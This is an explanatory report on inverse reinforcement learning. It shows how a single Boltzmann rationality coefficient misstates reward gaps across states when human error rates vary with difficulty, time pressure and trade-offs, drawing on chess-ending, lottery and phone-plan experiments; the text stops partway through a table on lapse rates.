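# State-dependent error rates and the comparison of inferred rewards across states

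## How a reward is inferred from imperfect choices

Inverse reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that infers which reward would account for the behaviour of a person or agent, called the demonstrator. A reward is a number that scores what happens at each step. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes down the reward and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much of it as possible. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave driving as an example of a task that suits the inverse approach, because it may be hard to write down exactly how a driver's various aims should trade off against each other, but one can watch an expert drive.

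Suppose a driver in a quiet car park has two options and picks the same one 95 times in 100. At a busy junction, the same driver can pull out or wait, and waits 73 times in 100. The usual method of inference implies that the car park decision matters about three times as much to the driver as the junction decision, though most people would guess that the junction matters more.

### States, values and gaps

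The standard setting is a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of step-by-step decisions. A state s is the situation in which the demonstrator makes one choice, including the options, the clock and what the demonstrator sees. An action a is one of the options. After each action, the world moves to a new state s′, with probabilities that depend on s and a, and the demonstrator receives a reward R(s, a, s′). A discount rate γ, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

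What a sensible demonstrator compares is long-run value, and immediate reward is only a part of that. The long-run value Q(s, a) is the total reward to expect from taking action a now and acting as well as possible afterwards:

Q(s, a) = expected value of [ R(s, a, s′) + γ · max Q(s′, a′) ],

where the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the next state. Pulling out in front of a lorry and waiting for it to pass may differ by a few seconds in immediate reward. In long-run value they differ enormously. The value gap Δ(s) is the difference in long-run value between two actions in one state, the better minus the worse, and it measures what a mistake in that state costs.

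Early work assumed a demonstrator who makes no mistakes. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) posed the problem as extracting a reward from observed, optimal behaviour. Real people make mistakes, and under this assumption even one mistake has probability zero given the reward the demonstrator holds. The second problem, which matters more here, is that perfect choices yield only inequalities. A driver who always waits for the lorry and always picks the better parking bay shows which action is better in each place, but not by how much.

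### The Boltzmann rule

The field soon moved to demonstrators who usually choose well. According to Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, a number of groups with different motivations converged on the same model, in which actions become exponentially more probable as their value rises. This is the Boltzmann rule, or softmax:

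P(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′)),

where the sum runs over all actions in the state. The number β is the rationality coefficient (economists call it the scale parameter). At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β goes to infinity the demonstrator always takes the best action.

Now divide the probability of one action by that of another in the same state. The sum underneath is the same for both and cancels:

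P(a | s) / P(b | s) = exp(β [Q(s, a) − Q(s, b)]).

The logarithm of the left-hand side is the log-odds, the logarithm of how many times more often the demonstrator chooses a than b. So

log-odds = β · Δ(s).

The rest of the report depends on this identity, which converts a frequency that an observer can count into an unobservable value gap. The driver in the car park has odds of 95 to 5, or 19 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 19 is 2.94. At the junction the odds are 73 to 27, and their natural logarithm is 0.99.

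| Share of choices going to the better action | Log-odds | Value gap if β = 1 | Value gap if β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 73% | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| 95% | 2.94 | 2.94 | 1.47 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 4.60 | 2.30 |

Doubling β halves every gap but doesn't change their ratios, so the car park appears about three times as important as the junction in both columns. Log-odds also rise steeply near certainty. Going from 95% to 99% accuracy removes only four errors in a hundred choices, but it adds 1.65 to the log-odds, which is more than the junction's total log-odds. An estimate of a large gap therefore depends on a few rare mistakes.

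In practice, a reward learner, the algorithm that infers the reward, seldom divides counts this way. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) combines prior knowledge with the expert's actions to get a probability distribution over rewards. The algorithm takes a candidate reward, computes the long-run values it implies and the probability of the observed choices under the Boltzmann rule, and weights the candidate by that probability and its prior. This gives more weight to candidates whose value gaps match the observed log-odds.

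Mistakes can help identify a person's reward. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) proved that when people compare two courses of behaviour, comparisons with Boltzmann noise narrow down the reward more than noiseless ones, given unlimited data. Noiseless comparisons reveal only which course is preferred, whereas the error rate under Boltzmann noise also depends on the size of the difference in reward. Skalse and colleagues add that the result relies heavily on the exact form of the noise. For example, a driver who errs one time in ten, however much the options differ in reward, would reveal only the order of the options.

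### Where the coefficient comes from

One reason to include β is that choices have no natural scale of reward. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) shows that multiplying every reward by some number and dividing β by the same number leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. Data on choices therefore identify only the product of β and the rewards. Setting β to 1 rescales the inferred rewards but preserves their ratios, as long as β is the same in every state.

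The coefficient β also determines how strongly one mistake counts against a candidate reward. Ghosal and colleagues show that if the demonstrator's choice loses an amount L under the true reward, the true reward assigns that choice a probability of at most exp(−βL). For a loss of 3, this bound is 5% when β is 1 but about 0.01% when β is 3, so the learner nearly rules out the true reward after one mistake. Rescaling the rewards cannot always correct this, because a prior or a fixed list of candidate rewards already commits the learner to a scale. Even so, Ghosal and colleagues found that earlier work often omitted β, which is equivalent to setting it to 1, or fixed it by rule of thumb. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that most current Bayesian methods still require the designer to specify it.

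*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) gives a deeper justification, starting from Herbert Simon's idea that people "satisfice", or settle for a satisfactory option instead of searching for the best one. The paper models this as a demonstrator whose expected reward falls short of the best available by an amount ε. Many patterns of choice satisfy that condition. To avoid assuming anything further, the paper uses the pattern with the greatest entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is.

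The calculation is short. Let option i have value r_i and probability p_i. The task is to maximise −Σ p_i ln p_i, subject to Σ p_i r_i = r_max − ε and Σ p_i = 1. Give the first constraint a multiplier β and the second a multiplier μ. Setting the derivative with respect to p_i to zero gives

−ln p_i − 1 + β r_i + μ = 0,

so p_i is proportional to exp(β r_i), which is the Boltzmann rule. The coefficient enters as the multiplier on the constraint, and the size of ε fixes it uniquely. As ε shrinks to zero, β goes to infinity. When ε equals the loss from choosing at random, β is zero, and for still larger losses β turns negative and describes somebody who favours the worse options.

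The maximum-entropy derivation justifies what a modeller should assume when only the average loss is known, but it is not evidence about how people err. It also applies to one set of options at a time, so β can differ between states even when the demonstrator tolerates the same loss in each. With two actions, the expected loss is the error rate times the gap in reward. Suppose a demonstrator accepts an expected loss of 0.1 in every state. Where the gap is 2, the demonstrator errs 5% of the time, and dividing the log-odds of a correct choice, 2.94, by the gap gives a β of 1.47. Where the gap is 1, the error rate is 10% and β is 2.20. β would be the same in every state if the demonstrator instead had one loss allowance for all states together and the modeller maximised the summed entropy of the choices, but the derivation does not favour either reading.

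Pitis derives the rule differently, more as a prescription for artificial agents than as a description of people. He mainly requires that the odds between two actions depend only on the difference in their values, whatever other actions are available. With three actions, the odds of a over c must equal the odds of a over b times the odds of b over c, and the exponential is the only increasing function that turns sums of gaps into products of odds. He assumes one choice rule for all states, and no axiom fixes β. The argument fails with only two actions, because any increasing function of the gap satisfies the condition. The driver has only two actions, so the choice of function affects the inferred sizes of the gaps. If the driver instead perceived each gap with bell-curve noise of constant spread, 95% and 73% would correspond to gaps of 1.64 and 0.61. The car park would still have the larger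 gap, but the ratio would be 2.7 instead of the 3.0 given by the Boltzmann rule.

The two-option case is common outside driving. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method for training language models, people pick the better of two outputs and a learner infers a reward from their picks. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) describes the Boltzmann assumption as the standard model of human decision-making in this setting, but departs from usual practice by letting the link between what people prefer and what they pick vary with context.

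### Order within a state, size across states

One goal of inferring a reward is to rank the actions within each state, for example to learn that waiting is better than pulling out at the junction. Another is to compare the differences in reward between actions across states, for example to learn whether a mistake at the junction is worse than a mistake in the car park. Ranking actions within a state is far easier.

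*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) examines how far a demonstrator can depart from the Boltzmann rule before a learner that assumes this rule infers a misleading reward. If the demonstrator takes every action at least occasionally and takes the best actions most often, then with unlimited data the learner infers a reward that has the right optimal policies in that environment, even if its assumptions about the error rates are otherwise wrong (a policy is a complete plan of what to do in each state). If the learner must also rank all policies correctly, including the imperfect ones, its assumed rule can be wrong only in the overall value of β. This guarantee does not cover a β that takes one value in the car park and another at the junction.

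For a machine that will act in the same environment and can always take the best action, knowing the order of the actions is enough. It needs more information when it must trade a loss in one state against a loss in another. Suppose an automated car, with a reward inferred from the driver, must choose between two routes. The first carries a one-in-ten chance of taking the worse action at the junction, and on the second the car is certain to take the worse action in the car park. The expected losses are 0.1 × Δ(junction) and Δ(car park), so the first route is better only if the junction gap is less than ten times the car park gap. The planner therefore needs the ratio of the gaps, which it can't get from knowing that waiting is better than pulling out. From the driver's error rates and a single β, it would infer a ratio of about one third and take the first route, which is a bad decision if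 the junction gap is really fifty times the car park gap.

Skalse and colleagues note that purely ordinal information is insufficient in stochastic environments, because weighing a gamble against a sure thing requires knowing how far apart the outcomes are. They also point out that training algorithms often fail to find the best policy, so it is prudent to rank the other policies correctly too. Knowing the sizes of the differences is not always enough either, since Skalse and Abate show that when a reward may depend on where an action leads, even a correct model of choice cannot guarantee the right optimal policies once the environment's transition probabilities change.

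The inference assumes, here and in what follows, that the better action is also the more likely one in every state. This rules out a driver who wrongly believes that lorries give way and therefore pulls out most of the time. An observer would infer that pulling out is the better action, and adjusting a positive β would not correct the mistake. The assumption also rules out some models in common use. Ghosal and colleagues replace Q in demonstrations with a "soft" value that adds a bonus for randomness in later choices, and Skalse and Abate observe that policies of this type can favour an action that is not the best. The strength of the tendency to choose the better action may still vary, so each state can have its own coefficient β(s), which can be any positive number. The driver's 0.99 at the junction is then β(s) times Δ(s), which could reflect a small gap, or a large gap with a smaller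 β(s) because traffic is fast and the view is poor.

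## Evidence that errors depend on difficulty and time as well as on stakes

To tell a small gap from a small β(s), an observer has to know the gap without inferring it from the driver's choices. This is seldom possible on a busy road, but it is possible in chess, where computers have worked out the true result of every move in the simplest positions, and in experiments where researchers set the rewards.

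### Chess endings

*Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2016) studies decisions in chess positions with at most six pieces. Programmers have solved all of these positions by working backwards from finished games. The resulting table, called a tablebase, lists whether each position is a win, a loss or a draw if both sides play perfectly. A blunder is a move that makes this result worse for the player who makes it. A win scores one point and a draw half a point, so a blunder loses either half a point or a whole point, and an observer knows the stakes to within a factor of two.

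The decisions came from about 200 million amateur games on the Free Internet Chess Server and about 1 million tournament games between the world's strongest players. Anderson and colleagues left out positions in which the player to move was already losing, since no move there can make the result worse. That left 24.6 million amateur decisions and 880,000 top-level ones.

The blunder potential of a chess position measures its danger as the share of legal moves that are blunders, which is also how often a player moving at random would blunder. Real players do much better than that, but their error rate rises steeply with blunder potential, and this effect outweighs large differences in skill. Chess ratings put most amateurs between 1000 and 2000, and a player rated 400 points above an opponent can expect about 0.91 points per game. Yet amateurs rated 1200 erred less often at any given blunder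 potential than amateurs rated 1800 did at a blunder potential 0.2 higher. Grandmasters rated 2700 blundered more often at a blunder potential of 0.9 than amateurs rated 1200 did at 0.3.

### Counting the ways to go wrong

These figures look like strong evidence against a constant rationality coefficient, but a constant coefficient can produce them. Anderson and colleagues fitted their data with a simple curve. They imagined a player who is c times as likely to pick any particular safe move as any particular blunder. If a position has n legal moves, of which b are blunders, this player's error rate is

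b / [c(n − b) + b].

The best fit was c ≈ 15 for the amateurs and c ≈ 100 for the top players.

Now take a player who follows the Boltzmann rule, and suppose that every safe move has value V and every blunder has value V − Δ. Each safe move gets weight exp(βV) and each blunder gets weight exp(β(V − Δ)). The probability of a blunder is then

b · exp(β(V − Δ)) / [(n − b) · exp(βV) + b · exp(β(V − Δ))] = b / [(n − b) · exp(βΔ) + b],

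which is the fitted curve with c = exp(βΔ). The amateurs' c of 15 corresponds to a βΔ of 2.71 and the top players' c of 100 to 4.61, in every position. Neither the stakes nor the coefficient has to change for the error rate to soar. In a position with one safe move and fifteen blunders, an amateur who prefers the safe move to each blunder by 15 to 1 will still go wrong half the time.

The table below follows from the fitted curve. The inferred gaps assume that β is 1.

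| Blunder potential | Error rate, c = 15 | Error rate, c = 100 | Gap inferred from right-or-wrong totals, c = 15 | Gap inferred move by move, c = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.7% | 0.1% | 4.91 | 2.71 |
| 0.5 | 6.3% | 1.0% | 2.71 | 2.71 |
| 0.9 | 37.5% | 8.3% | 0.51 | 2.71 |

A learner that records only whether each move was right or wrong would infer that the stakes are almost ten times as high in the safest positions as in the most dangerous ones. If it instead compared every legal move individually, it would infer the same stakes in every position. The number of bad options is therefore separate from the demonstrator's reliability, and a learner can correct for that number without letting β vary. An observer who lumps together the driver's several bad ways of pulling out makes the same mistake as the learner that records only right or wrong.

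Under the curve, the odds of a blunder are b/(n − b) divided by c, so raising the blunder potential from 0.4 to 0.6 multiplies those odds by 2.25. If 600 rating points can't make up for that, they must multiply c by less than 2.25, which adds less than 0.81 to βΔ. Skill therefore changes the coefficient by a moderate amount, and the number of bad moves accounts for the rest of the difference in blunder rates.

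The match with the Boltzmann rule is exact only when all blunders are equally bad. Anderson and colleagues point out that their curve treats blunders that turn a win into a draw the same as those that turn a win into a loss, whereas in standard models of this kind, the worse blunder is rarer.

### What the count leaves unexplained

Anderson and colleagues compared positions with the same n and b, and gave an algorithm the number of safe moves and blunders the opponent would have after each possible move. The algorithm distinguished blunders from correct moves with an average accuracy of 0.70. Adding the player's rating and the time left raised this only to 0.71. If only the number of bad moves and the size of the stakes mattered, information about the opponent's next turn should have helped little.

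They suggest that a bad move is harder to recognise when the opponent will have trouble punishing it. In positions with only one safe move, players blundered more often when the replies to a blunder were also risky. But lower stakes could produce the same pattern, because the tablebase assumes a perfect opponent, and against a fallible one, a blunder that is hard to punish does less harm than the tablebase implies. Neither explanation covers positions with only one blunder, where the pattern reversed, and the paper leaves the reversal as an open question.

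Time pressure provides cleaner evidence. In amateur games that gave each side three minutes for all its moves, the error rate hardly depended on the time remaining until about ten seconds were left, and then it rose sharply. The rise also appeared among players rated 1500 to 1599 when blunder potential was held fixed, so neither skill nor the number of bad moves explains it. A blunder changes the result on the board as much with three seconds left as with two minutes left. If the error rate in some position doubles from 6% to 12% as time runs out, the log-odds of a correct move drop from 2.75 to 1.99. A learner with a fixed β would conclude that the result had become more than a quarter less important.

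Part of the rise may still reflect stakes, because the tablebase ignores the clock. Someone with two seconds left may lose on time whatever happens on the board, and then a winning position is worth less than a full point. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since a good move takes no longer to play than a bad one once the player has found it. What the player lacks is time to look. The effect is also confined to the end of the game. In a sample made up half of blunders and half of correct moves, knowing only the time left gave a prediction accuracy of 0.53, against 0.73 for blunder potential alone. (Moves on which players spent longer were more often blunders, presumably because players spend longer when they don't know what to do.)

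The evidence from exact positions is harder to explain away. Some endings recur thousands of times in the amateur games, so Anderson and colleagues could hold the whole position constant and plot the error rate against rating. In many positions stronger players erred less, as expected. In several others rating made almost no difference, and in several more the stronger players erred more often. In the examples shown of this last type, the player to move has a forced win and can do no worse than draw, so giving up the win brings no long-term advantage.

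A single coefficient β per player cannot produce this pattern. Stronger players' lower overall error rate would imply that they have a higher β. Everyone who reaches the same position faces the same moves and the same half point, so stronger players should then err less in every such position. Supposing that they care less about the result doesn't explain the pattern either, because that would raise their error rate wherever half a point was at stake. The coefficient therefore has to depend on the position as well as on the player. However, there are only a few of these positions, and the plots do not hold the remaining time fixed, so time pressure may account for some of the difference.

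Chess is closer than most laboratory tasks to the demonstrations that reward learners use, because players make a sequence of decisions whose consequences arrive later. But chess is unusual because the values are known and the opponent is hostile. The amateur games were also extremely fast, so the size of the clock effect may not carry over to drivers or surgeons.

### Lotteries with a constant prize

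Most lottery experiments offer two options, so there is no need to count the bad ones. In *Quantifying Lottery Choice Complexity* (Enke and Shubatt, 2023), 1,148 people looked at lotteries, nearly always two at a time, and said which would have the highest average payout if a computer ran each one 100,000 times. The right answer does not depend on anyone's taste for risk. If the computer drew a decision for payment, a correct answer earned $10 and a wrong one earned nothing, whatever sums appeared in the lotteries, so the stake was the same in all 2,220 problems.

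The error rate varied across problems. It averaged 27%, and the middle half of the problems ranged from 14% to 38%. At those two error rates, the log-odds of a correct answer are 1.82 and 0.49. A learner that assumed a single β would therefore infer that a correct answer was worth 3.7 times as much in the easier problem as in the harder one, even though both paid $10. Some of this spread is chance, since about 22 people answered a typical problem, and an error rate near 25% then has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. But measurable features of the lotteries predicted the errors, which chance cannot explain.

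Enke and Shubatt combined these features into an index of complexity, which is the error rate they predict for a given problem. Errors were more common when the payouts were large, when there were many possible outcomes, when a lottery could lose money and when a probability was itself uncertain. Errors were less common when one lottery dominated the other, giving at least as good a chance of reaching any given sum. The closeness of the two lotteries' average payouts also mattered, but less than a feature that Enke and Shubatt call excess dissimilarity.

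The excess dissimilarity of two lotteries is the area between their curves minus the difference in their average payouts, where each curve plots the probability of winning no more than each sum. For example, lottery A pays $20 with probability 80%, lottery B pays $21 with probability 70%, and lottery B′ pays $70 with probability 21%. B and B′ both average $14.70, which is $1.30 less than A's average. The area between the curves is 2.7 for A and B, so their excess dissimilarity is 1.4. For A and B′ the area is 22.3 and the excess dissimilarity is 21.0. Comparing A with B is easy because B's prize is only $1 bigger and its chance of paying only 10 percentage points lower, whereas comparing A with B′ means weighing a much bigger prize against a much smaller chance.

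### From known answers to real choices

In an ordinary lottery choice, people follow their own tastes, so no outsider knows the right answer. Enke and Shubatt assumed that whatever makes it hard to find the lottery with the highest average payout also makes it hard to find the one a person prefers. To check this, they asked 250 people to choose between lotteries they would actually play and to report how sure they were of each choice. Average uncertainty about a problem correlated at 0.49 with the index. This supports the assumption but doesn't prove it, because people can feel sure and still be wrong.

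They then applied the index to about a million choices in 11,000 new problems, most of them from a data set that Peterson and colleagues published in 2021. The share of choices going to the lottery with the higher average payoff was 39 percentage points lower in the most complex problems than in the least complex. Two examples, which they say they picked by hand, illustrate this. In one, people could take $25 for certain or a lottery paying $18 with probability 99% and $33 otherwise. The lottery was worth $6.90 less on average, and 9% chose it. In the other, the worse lottery lost $30 with probability 80% and won $34 otherwise, while the better one lost $12 with probability 90% and won $7 otherwise. The difference in averages was $7.10, and 43% chose the worse lottery. The log-odds of choosing the better option are 2.31 and 0.28, so assuming a single β would make the first gap look eight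 times as large as the second. Attitudes to losses could explain part of that, but they can't explain why choice shares are compressed towards 50% throughout the data, including in problems with no losses.

Pooled choices also don't show whether people waver or differ in taste. If 73% of a crowd choose the better option, each person may waver, or 73% may always choose it while 27% prefer the other. Peterson and colleagues had each person answer the same problem five times in a row, which helps to separate these cases. The share of people who changed their answer at least once rose by 35 percentage points from the simplest to the most complex problems. So people waver more on complex problems, and differences in taste cannot explain that.

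Complexity also predicted mistakes better than closeness in value did. Enke and Shubatt estimated the value of each lottery with prospect theory, a standard model in which losses weigh more than gains and people distort probabilities. Depending on the measure of error, their complexity index explained 1.8 to 12.4 times as much of the variation between problems as the estimated value gap. The ratio was lowest for the measure closest to a reward learner's data, the share of choices that go against the option with the higher estimated value. For that measure, the index explained 36% of the variation and the value gap 20%. Even this difference may overstate the index's advantage, because any error in the estimated values makes the gap a weaker predictor. The index also includes the difference in average payouts, but controlling for that difference changed the pattern very little.

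The assumption that demonstrators favour the better action everywhere could fail if complexity turns people against complex options rather than just making them waver. Enke and Shubatt examined choices between a lottery and a sure sum. People chose more complex lotteries less often when the lottery was the correct answer (a correlation of −0.42 between complexity and choosing the lottery) and more often when it was the wrong answer (0.46). Across all such problems the correlation was zero, so people showed no general dislike of complexity, and their choices moved closer to 50–50 as complexity increased.

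### How varying reliability distorts inferred tastes

Errors that push choices closer to 50/50 can look like a preference. Suppose a lottery is better than a sure sum but hard to evaluate. People choose it less often than they would if it were simple, and an observer who ignores the difficulty concludes that they dislike risk. If the lottery is worse than the sure sum, the same errors make people choose it too often, and they appear to enjoy risk.

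Enke and Shubatt showed this with 2,678 problems that had no negative payouts. They assumed that people value a sum x at x raised to a power α, where α below 1 means aversion to risk and α above 1 means a liking for it. They estimated α at 0.77 in problems where the lottery had the higher average payout, and at 1.04 in the rest. A 50% chance of $20 is worth a certain $8.13 at the first value and $10.27 at the second. Nothing suggests that the participants' tastes changed between the two sets of problems. The estimates differed because mistakes pushed them in opposite directions. Experimenters mostly offer lotteries that pay at least as much on average as the sure sum, so Enke and Shubatt suspect that published estimates overstate people's aversion to small risks.

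To repair the estimates, they kept the Boltzmann rule but let the rationality coefficient depend on the problem. In place of one number for all problems they wrote

β(s) = η₀ + η₁ / C(s),

where η₀ and η₁ are numbers to estimate and C(s) measures how hard problem s is, apart from closeness in value. They obtained C(s) from the task with known answers. There they could divide the difference in average payouts by the log-odds of a correct answer, which gives the reciprocal of the coefficient, and then predict that quantity from the features of the lotteries. Setting η₁ to zero brings back the ordinary model with a constant β.

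A model in which people maximise average payout with constant β explained 46% of the variation in choice rates between problems. Adding one parameter, η₁, raised this to 60%. The full version of prospect theory, which has five more parameters than the basic model, explained 58% with a constant β and 69% with a varying one. With a constant β, prospect theory also predicted too many mistakes in simple problems and too few in complex ones. So modelling people's preferences in more detail did not remove the need to better model how reliably they act on them.

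These figures date from September 2023 and may change, since the paper has not yet appeared in a journal and Enke listed it in 2026 as under revision for *Econometrica*. For reward learning, the lottery results are most relevant when people compare two outputs on a screen. They are less informative about how one skilled driver's coefficient varies along a route, because a lottery choice is a single decision with no later moves and most of the evidence is averaged over many people.

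### Trade-offs as a source of difficulty

Excess dissimilarity predicts errors, but why should dissimilar options be hard to compare? Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, propose that people struggle when each option is better in some respects and worse in others. They make the ease of a comparison an increasing function of

|v(x) − v(y)| / d(x, y),

where the numerator is the value gap between options x and y, and d adds up the differences between them feature by feature, ignoring which option each difference favours. If all the differences favour the same option, d equals the gap and the ratio is 1, its maximum. If they nearly cancel, the ratio is close to zero.

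A customer who uses 10 gigabytes of data a month is deciding whether to leave a phone plan that costs $10 a month plus $4 per gigabyte, for a total of $50. One alternative costs $10 plus $3 per gigabyte, and another costs $30 plus $1 per gigabyte. Both come to $40, which is $10 less than the current plan. The first alternative has the same monthly fee and saves $10 on data, so d is 10 and the ratio is 1. The second costs $20 more in fees and saves $30 on data, so d is 50 and the ratio is 0.2. The stakes are equal, but the second comparison requires the customer to do some arithmetic.

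Shubatt and Yang tested the idea with 662 problems of this type. Participants chose a plan for an imaginary customer with known data use and earned money according to how much the customer saved. When one plan came close to dominating the other, about 5% of choices were wrong, and the error rate was five times as high in the problems with the lowest ratios. The log-odds of a correct choice thus fell from 2.94 to about 1.10, so a learner with one β would infer that the simple choices mattered 2.7 times as much as the hard ones. Controlling for the value gap did not change the relationship, and it was almost the same among the 82.5% of participants who reported using no calculator.

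If log-odds are proportional to the ratio, then β(s) is proportional to 1/d, so the coefficient falls as the trade-offs grow. The phone-plan experiment is the most direct evidence for this because the correct answers and the stakes are both known. Shubatt and Yang found similar patterns in choices between payments at different dates, where "errors" rose from about 5% to 50%, but they had to estimate how participants discounted the future to classify any choice as an error.

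With more than two options, difficulty can change an option's apparent value as well as lower the coefficient. Suppose x is the best option but hard to compare with z, and a third option is obviously worse than z. In Shubatt and Yang's model, seeing that z is better than the third option raises a person's estimate of z and draws choices away from x. This is inconsistent with the Boltzmann rule, under which the odds between x and z should depend only on their two values. No choice of β(s) can reproduce the effect if the coefficient multiplies fixed values.

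Their experiments on valuation show a related distortion. People usually chose a safer lottery over a riskier one when they compared the two directly, but priced the riskier one higher in dollars. When participants instead stated what chance of winning $24 would be equally good, they again favored the safer lottery. The inferred preference depended on which units made the comparison easy. A designer who asks demonstrators for valuations can therefore get the order wrong within a single state. This error is less likely when demonstrators choose between two options.

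### More options, and unfamiliar ones

In *Complexity and Sophistication*, Carvalho and Silverman (2019) tried to make an investment choice more complex without changing the available payouts. They had 700 Americans invest money in assets whose payouts depended on a coin toss, and randomly assigned each person to see either two assets or five. The three extra assets were mixtures of the first two, so any set of payouts available with five assets was also available with two. Among participants who had to invest, those who saw five assets chose portfolios with lower expected returns and lower risk, and more often chose a portfolio that was dominated by another available one.

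Since the attainable payouts were the same, differences in stakes cannot explain the extra mistakes. The design does not rule out the number of options as clearly. Five assets allow many more ways to assemble the same portfolio than two do. Three of the five are also already mixed, so somebody who spread money over them at random would tend to end up with a more balanced portfolio than somebody who did the same with two. A Boltzmann learner that treats each list of purchases as a separate action could therefore predict some shift towards lower risk with no change in β. As with the chess moves, the result depends on what the learner counts as an action.

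Carvalho and Silverman also let some participants take a fixed sum instead of investing. People with weaker financial skills often took it even when a riskless portfolio would have paid more. A model in which attention takes effort could account for much of the money they lost this way. A reward learner could infer a strong preference for the fixed sum from such a choice, when the person may only have wanted to avoid a hard problem.

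Evidence about unfamiliar states is more indirect. Carvalho and Silverman define complexity only for problems that a person already understands well enough, and they gave every participant a tutorial and two practice rounds. Enke and Shubatt left earlier problems out of their index, although they cite work by the economists Frydman and Jin on how past choice problems affect present ones. In chess, error rates fall smoothly as ratings rise, which fits the idea that experience reduces errors, but a rating also reflects talent and does not show whether a player has seen a particular position before. These studies support a lower coefficient for the driver when traffic is fast or the options are hard to compare. Using a lower coefficient at a junction the driver has never seen is an extrapolation from them.

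## How a single rationality coefficient produces wrong reward sizes

If a learner uses one rationality coefficient for every state but the demonstrator's coefficient varies across states, simple algebra gives the size of the resulting error.

The demonstrator's choices in state s have log-odds β(s) · Δ(s). A learner that assumes one coefficient β divides those log-odds by β and gets

inferred Δ(s) = β(s) · Δ(s) / β.

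Now divide the inferred gap in state s by the inferred gap in another state t. The assumed β cancels:

inferred Δ(s) / inferred Δ(t) = [Δ(s) / Δ(t)] × [β(s) / β(t)].

So the learner's estimate of the ratio of the gaps is the true ratio multiplied by the ratio of the coefficients. More data makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove the extra factor.

Suppose a driver's true reward gap in an empty car park is 1 and the coefficient is 3. The log-odds are then 3, and the driver picks the better action 95% of the time. At a crowded roundabout the true gap is 3, but the driver has to judge several cars at once and the coefficient is only 0.5. The log-odds there are 1.5, and the driver picks the better action 82% of the time. A learner with β = 1 infers gaps of 3 and 1.5. The inferred gap in the car park is therefore twice the one at the roundabout, when it should be a third of it. This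 ratio is wrong by a factor of 6, which is the car park coefficient divided by the roundabout coefficient.

The learner ranks the two states in the wrong order because their coefficients differ by a larger factor than their gaps do, and in the opposite direction. With a coefficient of 1.5 at the roundabout, the learner would understate the roundabout's importance but still rank it first. If the driver concentrated harder where more was at stake, the learner would overstate the roundabout's importance. For example, coefficients of 0.5 in the car park and 3 at the roundabout would make the roundabout look 18 times as important as the car park.

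Suppose a planner uses the inferred gaps and can guarantee the better action in only one of the two states, accepting the worse action in the other. It secures the car park, which saves 1 and gives up 3. Securing the roundabout would have saved 3 and given up 1, so the planner ends up 2 worse off than it could have been, although it calculates a gain of 1.5 from the inferred gaps.

A planner that had never watched the driver and assumed the two gaps were equal would have been wrong by a factor of 3 instead of 6. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) also found that, for simulated people with systematic biases such as short-sightedness or excessive optimism, inference that treated them as noisily rational could give worse results than keeping the prior. Those biases are different from a coefficient that varies between states, so the simulations support the general worry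 about using a wrong model of human error more than they support this particular case.

### Why a better value of β does not help

Since the assumed β cancels from the ratio, changing it only stretches or shrinks both gaps together:

| Assumed β | Inferred gap, car park | Inferred gap, roundabout | Roundabout ÷ car park |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.0 | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| 0.76 | 3.9 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
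| 3 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (true gaps) | 1.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

An assumed β of 3 gets the car park right and a β of 0.5 gets the roundabout right, but no value gets both.

Learning β from data has the same limit. Ghosal and colleagues estimate it by giving a person a known reward to pursue, then choosing the β that makes the person's feedback most probable. In their simulations, four calibration rewards with five pieces of feedback each were enough for the learner to do about as well as one that knew the true β. When the feedback was very noisy, it did much better than a learner that assumed β was 1. But a single β had generated all the simulated feedback of a given type, so there was one correct value. If the driver's calibration data came equally from the car park and the roundabout, this method would choose a β of 0.76, as in the second row of the table.

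The sensitivity tests in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* have the same design. They pair four kinds of simulated demonstrator, from random to optimal, with four assumed values of β, and each demonstrator has the same coefficient in every state of a grid. Both sets of experiments suggest that setting β too high does more harm than setting it too low, but neither tests what happens when one demonstrator's β(s) varies between states.

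A prior over rewards can complicate the algebra. If the learner starts with a firm belief about how large the gaps should be, the assumed β affects how far the data can move that belief. The inferred ratio may then shift towards whatever the prior favoured, whether or not that is correct.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Nonparametric Spatio-Temporal Subgoal Modeling* (2018) attributes the problem to the Boltzmann rule itself. Under this rule, an expert heading for a goal appears more skilled when the assumed reward at the goal is larger, and the model has no reference level for the expert's uncertainty across different scenarios. The paper looks for a rule whose predicted choices stay the same when all rewards are multiplied by a positive number or a constant is added to them. Such a rule would remove the arbitrary overall scale, but it would not by itself correct the driver's ratio,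 because that error arises when the two states have different multipliers.

### Lapses and the ceiling on inferred gaps

Some mistakes have nothing to do with the options. A driver glances at the radio, or a person comparing two video clips clicks without having watched them. A lapse is a choice made at random, with a probability λ that does not depend on the value gap. With two actions, half of the lapses land on the better action by luck, so the demonstrator chooses it with probability

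(1 − λ) · p + λ/2,

where p is the Boltzmann probability that applies the rest of the time. As the gap grows, p approaches 1 and the whole expression approaches 1 − λ/2. *Psychophysical measurements in children*, which deals with tests of perception, gives the example of a 5% lapse rate, which caps correct answers at 97.5%.

The ceiling in log-odds is ln[(2 − λ)/λ]. A lapse rate of 10% caps the share of correct choices at 95% and the log-odds at 2.94. A rate of 40% caps them at 80% and 1.39.

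| Log-odds without lapses | Observed log-odds, λ = 10% | Observed log-odds, λ = 40% |
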